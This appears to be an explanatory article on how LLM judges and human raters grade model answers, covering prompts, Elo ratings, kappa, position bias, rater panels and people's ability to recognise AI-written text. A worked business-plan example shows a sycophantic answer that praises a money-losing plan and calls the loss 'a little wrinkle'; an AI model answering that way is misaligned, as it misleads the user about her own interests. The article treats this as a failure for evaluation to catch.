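# Why human raters are still used alongside LLM judges, and how people notice differences in answer style

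## What do people and language models each do when they grade an answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. The people who build and compare these models need to know how good the replies are. A short script can grade a multiple-choice answer or a sum. A person or a more capable program has to grade an essay, medical advice or an opinion on a business plan, because many different replies would be acceptable and there is no answer key.

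Human raters graded answers first, and language models now do much of this work. An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher has prompted to score, label or compare answers written by other models or by people. Judges are much faster and cheaper than human raters. Developers and researchers still use human raters as well. Their main argument is that a judge's score can leave out things a reader would notice, such as flattery, evasiveness or an odd tone, although style can mislead human raters too.

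### How an LLM judge works

A judge model receives its instructions and the material to grade in a block of text called a prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, got its best results from a simple prompt with four parts. The instruction to grade and a scale describing every score stay the same for a whole test, while the question and the answer to grade change each time. For school essays, the scale ran from 1 to 6, and a 6 required "clear and consistent mastery". The model writes back a score, usually with a short justification, and an ordinary program extracts and stores the score.

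Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. A well-known prompt for this comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions to act as an impartial judge. The model should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the answers' length and order. It briefly explains its choice, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. Models do not reliably ignore the order, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

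Researchers usually turn such verdicts into a ranking with Elo ratings, a method from chess. Each comparison counts as a match, and the ratings are the numbers that best fit the results. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)) of their matches. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not why, so some people worry that they reward surface polish. Remeli and Hardt (2026) partly ease this worry in *Correct Looks Better*, where they found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy when there were correct answers to check against.

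Pairwise comparison takes much more work as the number of models grows, because the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Scoring answers one at a time avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

The other common method is rubric scoring, in which a grader checks an answer against a written list of criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI. Each rubric item has a criterion, a number of points, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion. The points are negative if the criterion describes something a good answer should avoid.

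*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, includes a rubric prompt in current use. The judge receives the task, one rubric item and the submitted work. It must rely only on evidence in the work, pass the item only if the work fully satisfies it, give no partial credit and write a concise reason. Three models from three companies share the grading, and one of them decides each item. This limits the effect of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by models like it.

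A rubric replaces one vague impression with several narrow decisions, which often makes ratings more consistent. The score then depends on what the rubric's author thought to include.

### Four kinds of human evidence

"Human evaluation" can refer to quite different activities, and they differ a great deal in price.

Expert ratings cost the most. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, grading a single model takes roughly 2,000 hours of professional time, about a working year. Experts are paid for their specialist knowledge. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a non-expert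 may find a medical answer coherent and reassuring while missing a dangerous omission.

Crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through online platforms such as Prolific, are much cheaper. Dev and colleagues worked out one case in detail. Administrative assistants with no special expertise in writing took about five hours to grade 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 a person. At the rates Prolific recommends, the same five hours would have cost about $80. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, graded the essays in ten seconds for 19 cents. (The 19 cents leaves out the expert grades that the researchers needed to find out whether the model had graded well.)

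Crowdworkers can judge whether a text reads smoothly, whether it stays on the subject and which of two answers they prefer. They are a weak substitute for experts when the judgement needs training, and researchers have to check their work for carelessness. The choice of human raters can also change how well an LLM judge appears to perform. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. Ratings from the larger of the small open models tested as judges were much closer to the experts' ratings than to those of all eight people together.

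Votes from ordinary users cost very little to collect. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types any question, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. Companies also collect feedback inside their own products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, side-by-side preferences and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version before everyone else gets it. Users bring their own questions and reasons for asking, and they are the right people to ask whether an answer felt helpful, but they often can't tell whether it was true.

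Expert testers are experienced people who talk freely with a model before its release and report how it behaves, though they don't have to score it. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks". Its testers are model designers who know the company's Model Spec, a document setting out how its models should behave, and they spend significant time with each new model to get a feel for whether it seems helpful and respectful. Unlike a rater who is given two finished answers, a tester can push back, follow up on a hunch or return to a subject later.

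Human testing takes the time of a few scarce people, and the result is hard to pin down. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes how hard it can be to tell what is off about a model, and how testers can begin to suspect that they are talking themselves into an opinion. A manager faces an awkward decision when a model has a dozen good scores but feels slightly wrong to testers.

In measurement theory, a grading method is reliable if it gives the same rating when repeated, and valid if it measures the quality it was meant to measure. A method can be reliable without being valid. Raters who always prefer the longer answer will be very consistent, but their ratings may have nothing to do with correctness. User satisfaction may be a valid measure of how helpful an answer seemed but not of how accurate it was. The same cautions apply to LLM judges.

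### How LLM judging became standard

A June 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made LLM judging respectable. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast around 3,000 votes.

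Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the opening questions, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time and guessing would have given 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4's agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena was similar, at 87% without ties. "Over 80% agreement", about the same as between people, was easy to remember and inexpensive to act on, though how much such percentages prove is a separate question.

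People quickly began using LLM judges. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), published the same month by LMSYS, the group behind the website, listed MT-Bench scores from GPT-4 beside ratings based on 42,000 user votes. The method has since spread to GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automatic grader to imitate their professional graders and released it because the professionals were so expensive, but said they did not consider it a full substitute. Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of the 220 public tasks, with LLM judges making the comparisons.

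The 2023 study tested helpfulness and largely left out safety, which also limits the work built on it. Zheng and colleagues noted that honesty and harmlessness were crucial too, and that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. They expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a different prompt. They may be right, but an agreement figure for helpfulness can't establish that.

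### Two meanings of "human alignment"

Papers on LLM judges often report "human alignment", which in this field usually means how closely a judge's scores match human scores. Cong and colleagues use the phrase this way. "Agreement" is a plainer word for this and avoids confusion with alignment in AI safety, which means how far a model's behaviour fits what people want and value, for example by being honest and not flattering them. OpenAI uses the word in this second sense when it writes of "aligning model values with people's welfare".

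A judge's high agreement with human raters is evidence of alignment only if the raters were grading the right thing. Suppose a group of raters gives high marks to answers that compliment them. A judge that reproduces those marks will have excellent agreement with the group, but a developer who uses it to pick the highest-scoring model will end up with a model that flatters users, which is a failure of alignment.

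### Style, substance and a business plan

An answer's style is its length, formatting, wording, tone and warmth. Its substance is the facts, reasoning and advice it gives, along with what it omits. Graders often try to judge the two separately. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail rubric items to check whether the work follows the instructions and reaches the right conclusions. It then compares submissions in pairs to decide which is more professionally presented. The GDPval experts weighed everything together, but they also wrote down their reasons, from which the researchers found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy.

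With slide layouts this sort of separation works tolerably well. It is much harder with tone, because tone can carry a message.

In an invented example, a woman shows a model her plan to leave her job and sell weekly meal boxes for $40 each, and asks for its opinion. Ingredients and packaging cost $31 per box and the courier costs $12, so she will lose $3 on every box, and more customers will increase the loss.

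One answer begins by saying that the plan loses $3 a box, that growth will make this worse, and that she needs a higher price or cheaper delivery before she goes any further. The other begins by calling the plan inspiring and her passion unmistakable, and predicts that customers will love it. Further down, it mentions a little wrinkle to iron out along the way: each box currently comes out $3 short, which would add up as orders grow, so a higher price or cheaper delivery might be worth a look.

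A judge then grades both answers using a rubric for correctness and completeness. The rubric gives four points for noticing that each box loses money, two for the right amount, two for seeing that growth makes the losses worse, and two for a workable remedy. Both answers correctly get ten out of ten because each includes every item. But to the woman, they would seem to come from two different advisers. She would probably go back to her sums after reading the first answer, but might well hand in her notice after reading the second.

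The second answer is mildly sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what pleases them even when that is untrue or against their interests. It is hard to tell whether the problem is one of style or substance. The praise and soft wording are style, but calling the flaw "a little wrinkle" is also a false claim about how serious it is. A rubric author who anticipated this could add an item that deducts points for playing down a fatal problem, and the two answers would then score differently. A pairwise comparison with the 2023 prompt might favour either answer, since the prompt does not list candour or tone among the qualities to judge.

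## How well do LLM judges agree with people, and what does the figure show?

The 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 is raw agreement, the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person gave the same verdict. Two graders will sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do depends on the number of possible verdicts and how often each grader uses each one.

### Correcting for luck

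Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance alone would produce. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

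Suppose a person and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail, and they agree on 80 of them. If each passes half of the answers, they would both pass 25% (0.5 × 0.5) by chance and both fail another 25%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose each passes 80 of the 100 answers, and they still agree on 80. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

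The lower figure is fair. With these numbers, both graders must have passed the same 70 answers and failed the same 10, so the judge caught only half of the 20 answers that the person failed. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

A similar thing happened in *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of chatbots that give people emotional support over a long period. A judge and human raters scored a sample of 30 dialogues. For one version of the chatbot, their scores were identical 86.7% of the time, but weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was just 0.19 because the people had given nearly everything a high score. *ES-MemEval* treats the identical scores as a sign that the judge works reasonably well. The low kappa doesn't prove that it works badly, but a sample with hardly any bad replies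 can't show whether a judge would recognise one.

### Twenty-one judges on the same tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest study of raw agreement and kappa side by side, *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they used 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. On the MT-Bench comparisons, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below its raw agreement, which they call "exact match". Some of their results are below. JudgeBench is a set of 350 harder items labeled by which answer is correct rather than which one people preferred.

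| Judge | Exact match, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 83.0% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Luck explains only part of the drop from 85% exact match to a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues calculated exact match after dropping the comparisons that people had called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them. Without ties, a guess would be right about half the time, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from the ties, on which judges and people agree poorly. Zheng and colleagues' own agreement figure fell from 85% to 66% when they included ties.

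Norman and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say that MT-Bench has an even spread of labels and that this raises chance agreement. But the formula implies that an even spread lowers it. In the pass-or-fail example, chance agreement was lowest when both graders split their marks evenly.

Their comparison of the two benchmarks shows that OpenAI's models got much better at picking the correct answer between 2024 and 2026, with kappa on JudgeBench rising from 0.31 to 0.61. Over the same period, the models' agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench barely changed. A likely reason is that people often disagree with each other about these answers (two human raters agreed 81% of the time in 2023, excluding ties), so even an excellent judge can't agree with all of them. A judge can also agree with people relatively well but be poor at picking the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked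 fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

All of these figures are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or restricted where possible, so they may understate what the models can do.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

If a judge gives the same verdict every time, that is evidence of its reliability but not its validity, though developers sometimes cite this consistency in a judge's defense.

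Norman and colleagues gave 17 of the judges the same comparisons several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. They also showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. With Qwen 3 8B, one position won about 69% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and one position won about 62% of the time.

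Position bias isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6's choices between the first and second answers were within half a point of an even split. Detecting the bias requires swapping the order of the answers, as Zheng and colleagues did, because repeating a test in the same order will never reveal it.

The same problem arises when judges give scores instead of choosing between answers. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, asked nine people and two small open models to score 300 answers from 0 to 100. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score on all three attempts for 97% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the people's average. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.) Its scores were also 23 points too high on average. The people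 agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two of them, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the model's low correlation.

### One judge, two panels

Human ratings that are reliable but not valid are a particular problem for LLM judges, because researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's.

The 1,600 news summaries that Cong and colleagues used come from SummEval, a dataset that keeps the ratings of its three experts and five crowdworkers separate. Narayanan (2026) used this separation in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* to change only the people while keeping the judge and the summaries the same. Sixteen summarisation systems had each summarised the same 100 articles, and both panels had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had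 six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family rate them as well.

On average across the four qualities, the largest model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Whether the judge seems decent or not worth using therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

A weak model doesn't seem to explain why the judge's ratings barely correlated with the crowdworkers'. The largest model was 64 times the size of the smallest, and over that range the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts were also no better than the judge at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings.

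The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. For coherence, the panel's average rating had a respectable reliability of 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts.

Researchers often allow for noise in human ratings by dividing a judge's correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability. For coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 but leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03. The correction assumes that the panel is measuring the right thing with some random error, so it doesn't account for a panel that is consistently measuring something else.

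Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system had written the summary. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce, and for the experts it was between 18% and 34%. The crowdworkers' ratings depended much more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation, against about 6% by chance. So they were reacting to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. They may have enjoyed some stories more than others, but the study doesn't identify the cause, though it does rule out the length of the summaries.

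The crowdworkers' ratings don't help identify which system writes the best summaries, however reliable those ratings are. The experts' ratings do distinguish between the systems, but they might do so for bad reasons. The experts also had an advantage in reliability, because they rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores the second time. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the two rounds, but seeing each other's scores would make people agree more whether or not their ratings became more accurate.

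Narayanan used one dataset and one family of judges, and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The crowdworkers in this dataset had passed a screening and earned about $12 an hour. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) report contrary evidence in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They tested 11 models on a wide range of datasets, and on graded ratings all of the models correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, though they call this speculative. Their experts and non-experts mostly rated different material, so the comparison is less controlled than the one on SummEval. Still, an agreement figure means little without a description of the raters.

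### How well would a person have done?

Claims that an LLM judge has reached "human level" depend on a figure for how well people do, and that figure is easy to get wrong. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in software engineering, where researchers use LLM judges to rate things like explanations of computer code.

Researchers usually combine several people's ratings of an item into one pooled label, such as the average or median, and then measure how well the judge agrees with it. Pooling cancels out many individual quirks, so the pooled label is easier to match than one person's rating. If the researchers then compare this result with how well individual people agree with each other, the judge has had an easier target than the people.

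The effect can be large. Suppose half of the variation in each person's ratings reflects an opinion they all share and half is noise. Any two people's ratings would then have a correlation of 0.50, but one person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of five other people's. A judge exactly as noisy as a person would also get about 0.65, and would seem to beat the "human" figure of 0.50.

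The matched human baseline fixes this by giving people the same kind of target. He and colleagues take one person out of the panel, pool everyone else's ratings, and compare that person's ratings with the pooled label. They repeat this for each person and calculate a single agreement figure, Krippendorff's alpha, from all the results. Alpha is related to kappa, can handle more than two raters, and gives partial credit for near misses.

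They reanalysed three sets of ratings:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three ratings each
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why, with six ratings each
- 124 pieces of code that nine students had rated for readability

On readability, the judge, Mistral Large, had an agreement of 0.28 with the pooled label, below the matched human baseline of 0.40. The judge appears to do better than the students when its score is compared with their agreement with each other, which was 0.23. Across all three sets, the best judge from the original study scored below the human baseline in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30.

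Judges have often looked most impressive on the items that people disagree about. Half of the commit messages were in this group when it came to how well they explained the reason for a change. On these, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the people. The matched baseline was 0.57, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. (GPT-4 did keep a small lead, of 0.07, when He and colleagues compared it with the raters one at a time.)

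The results for code summaries are harder to interpret. Where all three people had given different scores for how well a summary covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was between 0.41 and 0.45, while the people's agreement was about zero. Matching the baseline made no difference. The people's agreement was bound to be low because this group included only summaries they had disagreed about.

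He and colleagues tested this by scoring one human rater as though that person were the judge, using only the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions. A lead like this is therefore not evidence that a judge decides difficult cases better than people do.

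Newer models were not clearly better judges. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with people more than the original judges did in at most four of the nine comparisons. On the conciseness of Java summaries, their agreement with people was much lower, between −0.01 and 0.24, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo.

I doubt this means the newer models have worse judgement. The original studies chose their judges and prompts because they worked best on these same ratings, and the newer models had to use those prompts unchanged. The newer models may also have applied a stricter or different standard for "concise". But replacing a judge with a more capable model won't automatically bring the ratings closer to those of a particular group of people, so someone has to check.

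### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

An LLM judge can sometimes outperform people even in a comparison without pooled labels. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 difficult management questions and graded the answers of six leading models. Two experts graded each answer independently, and the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded all the answers in the same way.

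They compared the rankings of the six answers to each question using Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the experts' order of preference, tau was 0.34 between two experts and 0.47 between the judge and an expert. Ignoring ties, this means that two experts agreed on the order of a pair about 67% of the time, while the judge and an expert agreed about 74% of the time. The judge also agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other when the rankings came from rubric scores or checklists.

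Arnal and colleagues call it "wrong-headed" to conclude that the judge represents the average expert better than another expert would. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average scores for the six models ranged from 3.04 to 4.14, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. The judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and the researchers argue that this wider spread produced the stronger correlation.

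This can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching a scale doesn't change the order. It probably matters that a judge that sees big differences between models will rank them in much the same order from question to question. Experts see smaller differences, so their rankings depend more on the details of each answer. Two experts will therefore disagree quite often, and a judge that stays close to the overall order will agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

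The judge's steadier rankings are an advantage if the experts' rankings vary because experts get tired or careless, but not if they vary because a usually excellent model sometimes gives poor advice that the experts notice and the judge misses. The correlation would be the same in either case. The judge and the experts still ranked the six models in the same order overall. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, so it isn't clear how common these results are.

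In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), human raters had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. Of the 54 LLM judges tested, 23 were within the normal human range of agreement, and four were above it, which the paper calls "super-consistent".

### Large differences between tasks

How well LLM judges agree with people varies widely by task. Bavaresco and colleagues collected 20 datasets with over 70,000 items in a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to JudgeBench). GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 when it judged whether answers followed ordinary instructions. On one set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, it was −0.24, which is worse than chance. The average across the datasets scored with kappa was 0.28.

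The safety results need some care because models often refused to rate sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and the researchers replaced these responses with random ratings. People also disagreed a lot about the conversations. In the set where GPT-4o got −0.24, the estimated agreement between one person and the whole panel was only 0.27. The models were also from 2024. Still, a developer who had tested a judge on instruction following would have been badly wrong to trust it on safety.

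Differences can be just as large within one task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) looked at how chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis. Three models judged the replies against several criteria, and their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as the best of the three models on its own. Kappa was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" but only 0.34 for "Embellishes". Deciding whether a reply embellishes takes more interpretation than checking whether it refers the user to help.

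Judgments of sycophancy show a similar pattern. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o and human raters judged when a model gave in to a user who kept pushing. In debates, where the user's position was explicit and the model plainly agreed or disagreed, raw agreement was 98% and kappa was 0.92. When the user's question rested on a false assumption, models often replied with a soft correction or neutral wording, and agreement was 81% with a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4o agreed less with the human raters when the model's position was less clear, and those are the cases where a developer would most want a second opinion.

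How much agreement is enough depends on what the scores are for. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tests programming assistants that talk with a user while they work. Its judge agreed only moderately with people on whether a conversation was coherent, with a weighted kappa of 0.51. But when people's ratings showed a significant difference between two assistants, the judge ranked them in the same order 84% of the time. Errors on individual conversations partly cancel out over many conversations. A developer could reasonably use this judge to choose between two assistants, but shouldn't rely on it to find which conversations went wrong.

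In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues had judges evaluate social conversations between several people with distinct personalities. Even with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash as judges, kappa was only about 0.11 to 0.17. The judges could tell when a conversation had wandered far off topic, but otherwise they tended to prefer lines that sounded like an AI assistant over lines that sounded like people talking. Averaging over more conversations would not remove this preference, because errors cancel out only if they don't all point the same way.

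## How well do people tell answers apart by style, and what lets them do it?

In those social conversations, LLM judges preferred lines that sound like an AI assistant. If judges have this preference, someone else has to notice how the lines sound, but for years experiments suggested that most people couldn't.

### Readers who might as well have tossed a coin

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious readers on Amazon, collects some of the main findings on how well people recognize AI writing. In six experiments, 4,600 people trying to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones were right 50% to 52% of the time. Untrained readers could not distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. Readers judging poetry were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and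 beauty.

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which even trained applied linguists failed to identify the research abstracts that a model had written.

Similar results hold for newer models and readers more familiar with them. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found that they could not reliably tell human writing from the output of six LLMs, some of them quite small. But each person made only about two judgments, and the average can hide a few people who are very good at it.

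### Five people who were nearly always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether readers could tell human-written articles from AI-generated ones in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paired each of 150 articles from American publications, such as the New York Times and National Geographic, with a model-written article of the same title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers saw the 300 articles in random order, in batches of 60, and did not know about the pairing. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted their clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

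Five freelancers read the first batch of articles. Four of them never used LLMs, or used them only for tasks other than writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited LLM-written text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then hired four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and all four did well on the same articles. These five "experts" read the other four batches. Nobody trained them or told them which answers they had got wrong.

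| How the AI articles were made | Caught by majority vote | Caught by individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87–100%, lowest to highest across all plain and paraphrased GPT-4o articles |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80–100% |
| o1-Pro | 96.7% | 17–100% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to seem human | 100% | 0–100% |

By majority vote, the experts misclassified only one of 300 articles, an o1-Pro article they judged to be human-written. The four non-experts caught 56.7% of the AI articles in their batch but also mislabeled 51.7% of the human-written articles as AI-generated. Their average confidence was 4.03, only slightly below the experts' 4.39.

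The experts' most common clue was vocabulary, which about 53% of their explanations mentioned. They had learned which words models overuse, such as "crucial", "vibrant" and "testament", while non-experts tended to suspect any fancy word. About 36% of the experts' explanations mentioned sentence structure, including lists of exactly three things and the formula "not only this but also that". Experts also complained of vague, optimistic endings, quotations that all sounded like the same speaker, and safe, unsurprising storytelling. Non-experts often took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a poor clue in a newspaper. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse was true.

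One expert took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. This method stopped working when the articles came from o1-Pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and the expert caught only five of 30. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their clues and told o1-Pro to avoid them, and the same expert caught none. The other four experts relied on different clues and outvoted these mistakes, so the majority vote is a better measure of the group's ability than of any one expert's.

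### A good eye or a suspicious mind?

A reader who labels 90% of all articles as AI without reading them will catch 90% of the AI articles. The same reader will also accuse 90% of the human authors. To separate an ability to see the difference from a readiness to say "AI", psychologists use the sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of AI articles that the reader labels as AI. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of human articles that the reader labels as AI. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The indiscriminate reader's H and F are equal, so d′ is zero.

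The formula is based on the idea that each article gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions form one bell curve for AI articles and another for human articles, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. The reader says "AI" whenever an impression passes a threshold. A more suspicious reader has a lower threshold, which raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

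With a hit rate of 92.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on the first batch, the experts had a d′ of 1.45 − (−1.75), or about 3.2. For the non-experts it was 0.17 − 0.04, or about 0.1. (Elsewhere, Russell and colleagues give the experts' false-alarm rate as 3.3%, which makes little difference.)

A statistic called the criterion measures the threshold. It equals minus the average of z(H) and z(F), and zero means no leaning either way. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports it alongside d′ in a study of how language models judge AI text. For Russell and colleagues' readers, it works out at about 0.15 for the experts and −0.11 for the non-experts. The non-experts were therefore neither very trusting nor very suspicious, but they couldn't tell the difference.

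People can also notice a difference without disliking it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) used a related measure that separates discrimination from bias, and found that ordinary people could tell an LLM's legal advice from a lawyer's but still favoured the LLM's.

### How far does the experts' skill extend?

Five freelancers reading American journalism are a small sample, but other people have done well too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators working in several languages correctly classified 87.6% of roughly 9,000 examples. Human raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) were also good at spotting survey answers that respondents had got from an LLM. The study attributes this to respondents not trying to hide their LLM use, and predicts that the raters' success will be temporary.

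Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, report a failure that is harder to reconcile with these successes. Their 69 readers had a background in machine learning and had all used LLMs. They were confident in their answers but could not reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written or edited.

There are several possible reasons. An abstract of 150 to 200 words contains fewer clues than an article, and people also write abstracts to a formula. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose habits the readers may not have known. Someone can also use LLMs every day for programming without paying much attention to their prose, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts worked with words for a living.

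### Telling one model from another

All of these experiments asked people to tell AI text from human text. Someone checking an LLM judge usually has a different task, which is to compare two AI answers, often from an old and a new version of the same model. A reader who has learned that models overuse "testament" may find two AI articles equally suspicious and not realize that they came from different companies' models.

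Replies from different models differ enough for software to often tell them apart, but this doesn't show whether a person would notice the differences. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort text into categories, to identify which model had written a reply. The classifiers were highly accurate across models from different companies. They were less accurate within one family of models, reaching at most 85.5% for any pair and 59.8% when choosing among the whole set. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that frontier models can now often name the company whose model wrote a text.

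Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a system to put such differences into words. They call each one a "vibe", meaning a scale on which two answers can differ in a way people can perceive, such as from formal to friendly. The system works in stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales on which the two models differ.
2. Two cheaper LLM judges decide which answer in each pair is further along each scale. They see every pair in both orders.
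3. The system drops scales on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ.
4. GPT-4o looks again at the pairs that the remaining scales fail to sort, and proposes new ones.

Simple statistical models then use the scores to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer a user preferred.

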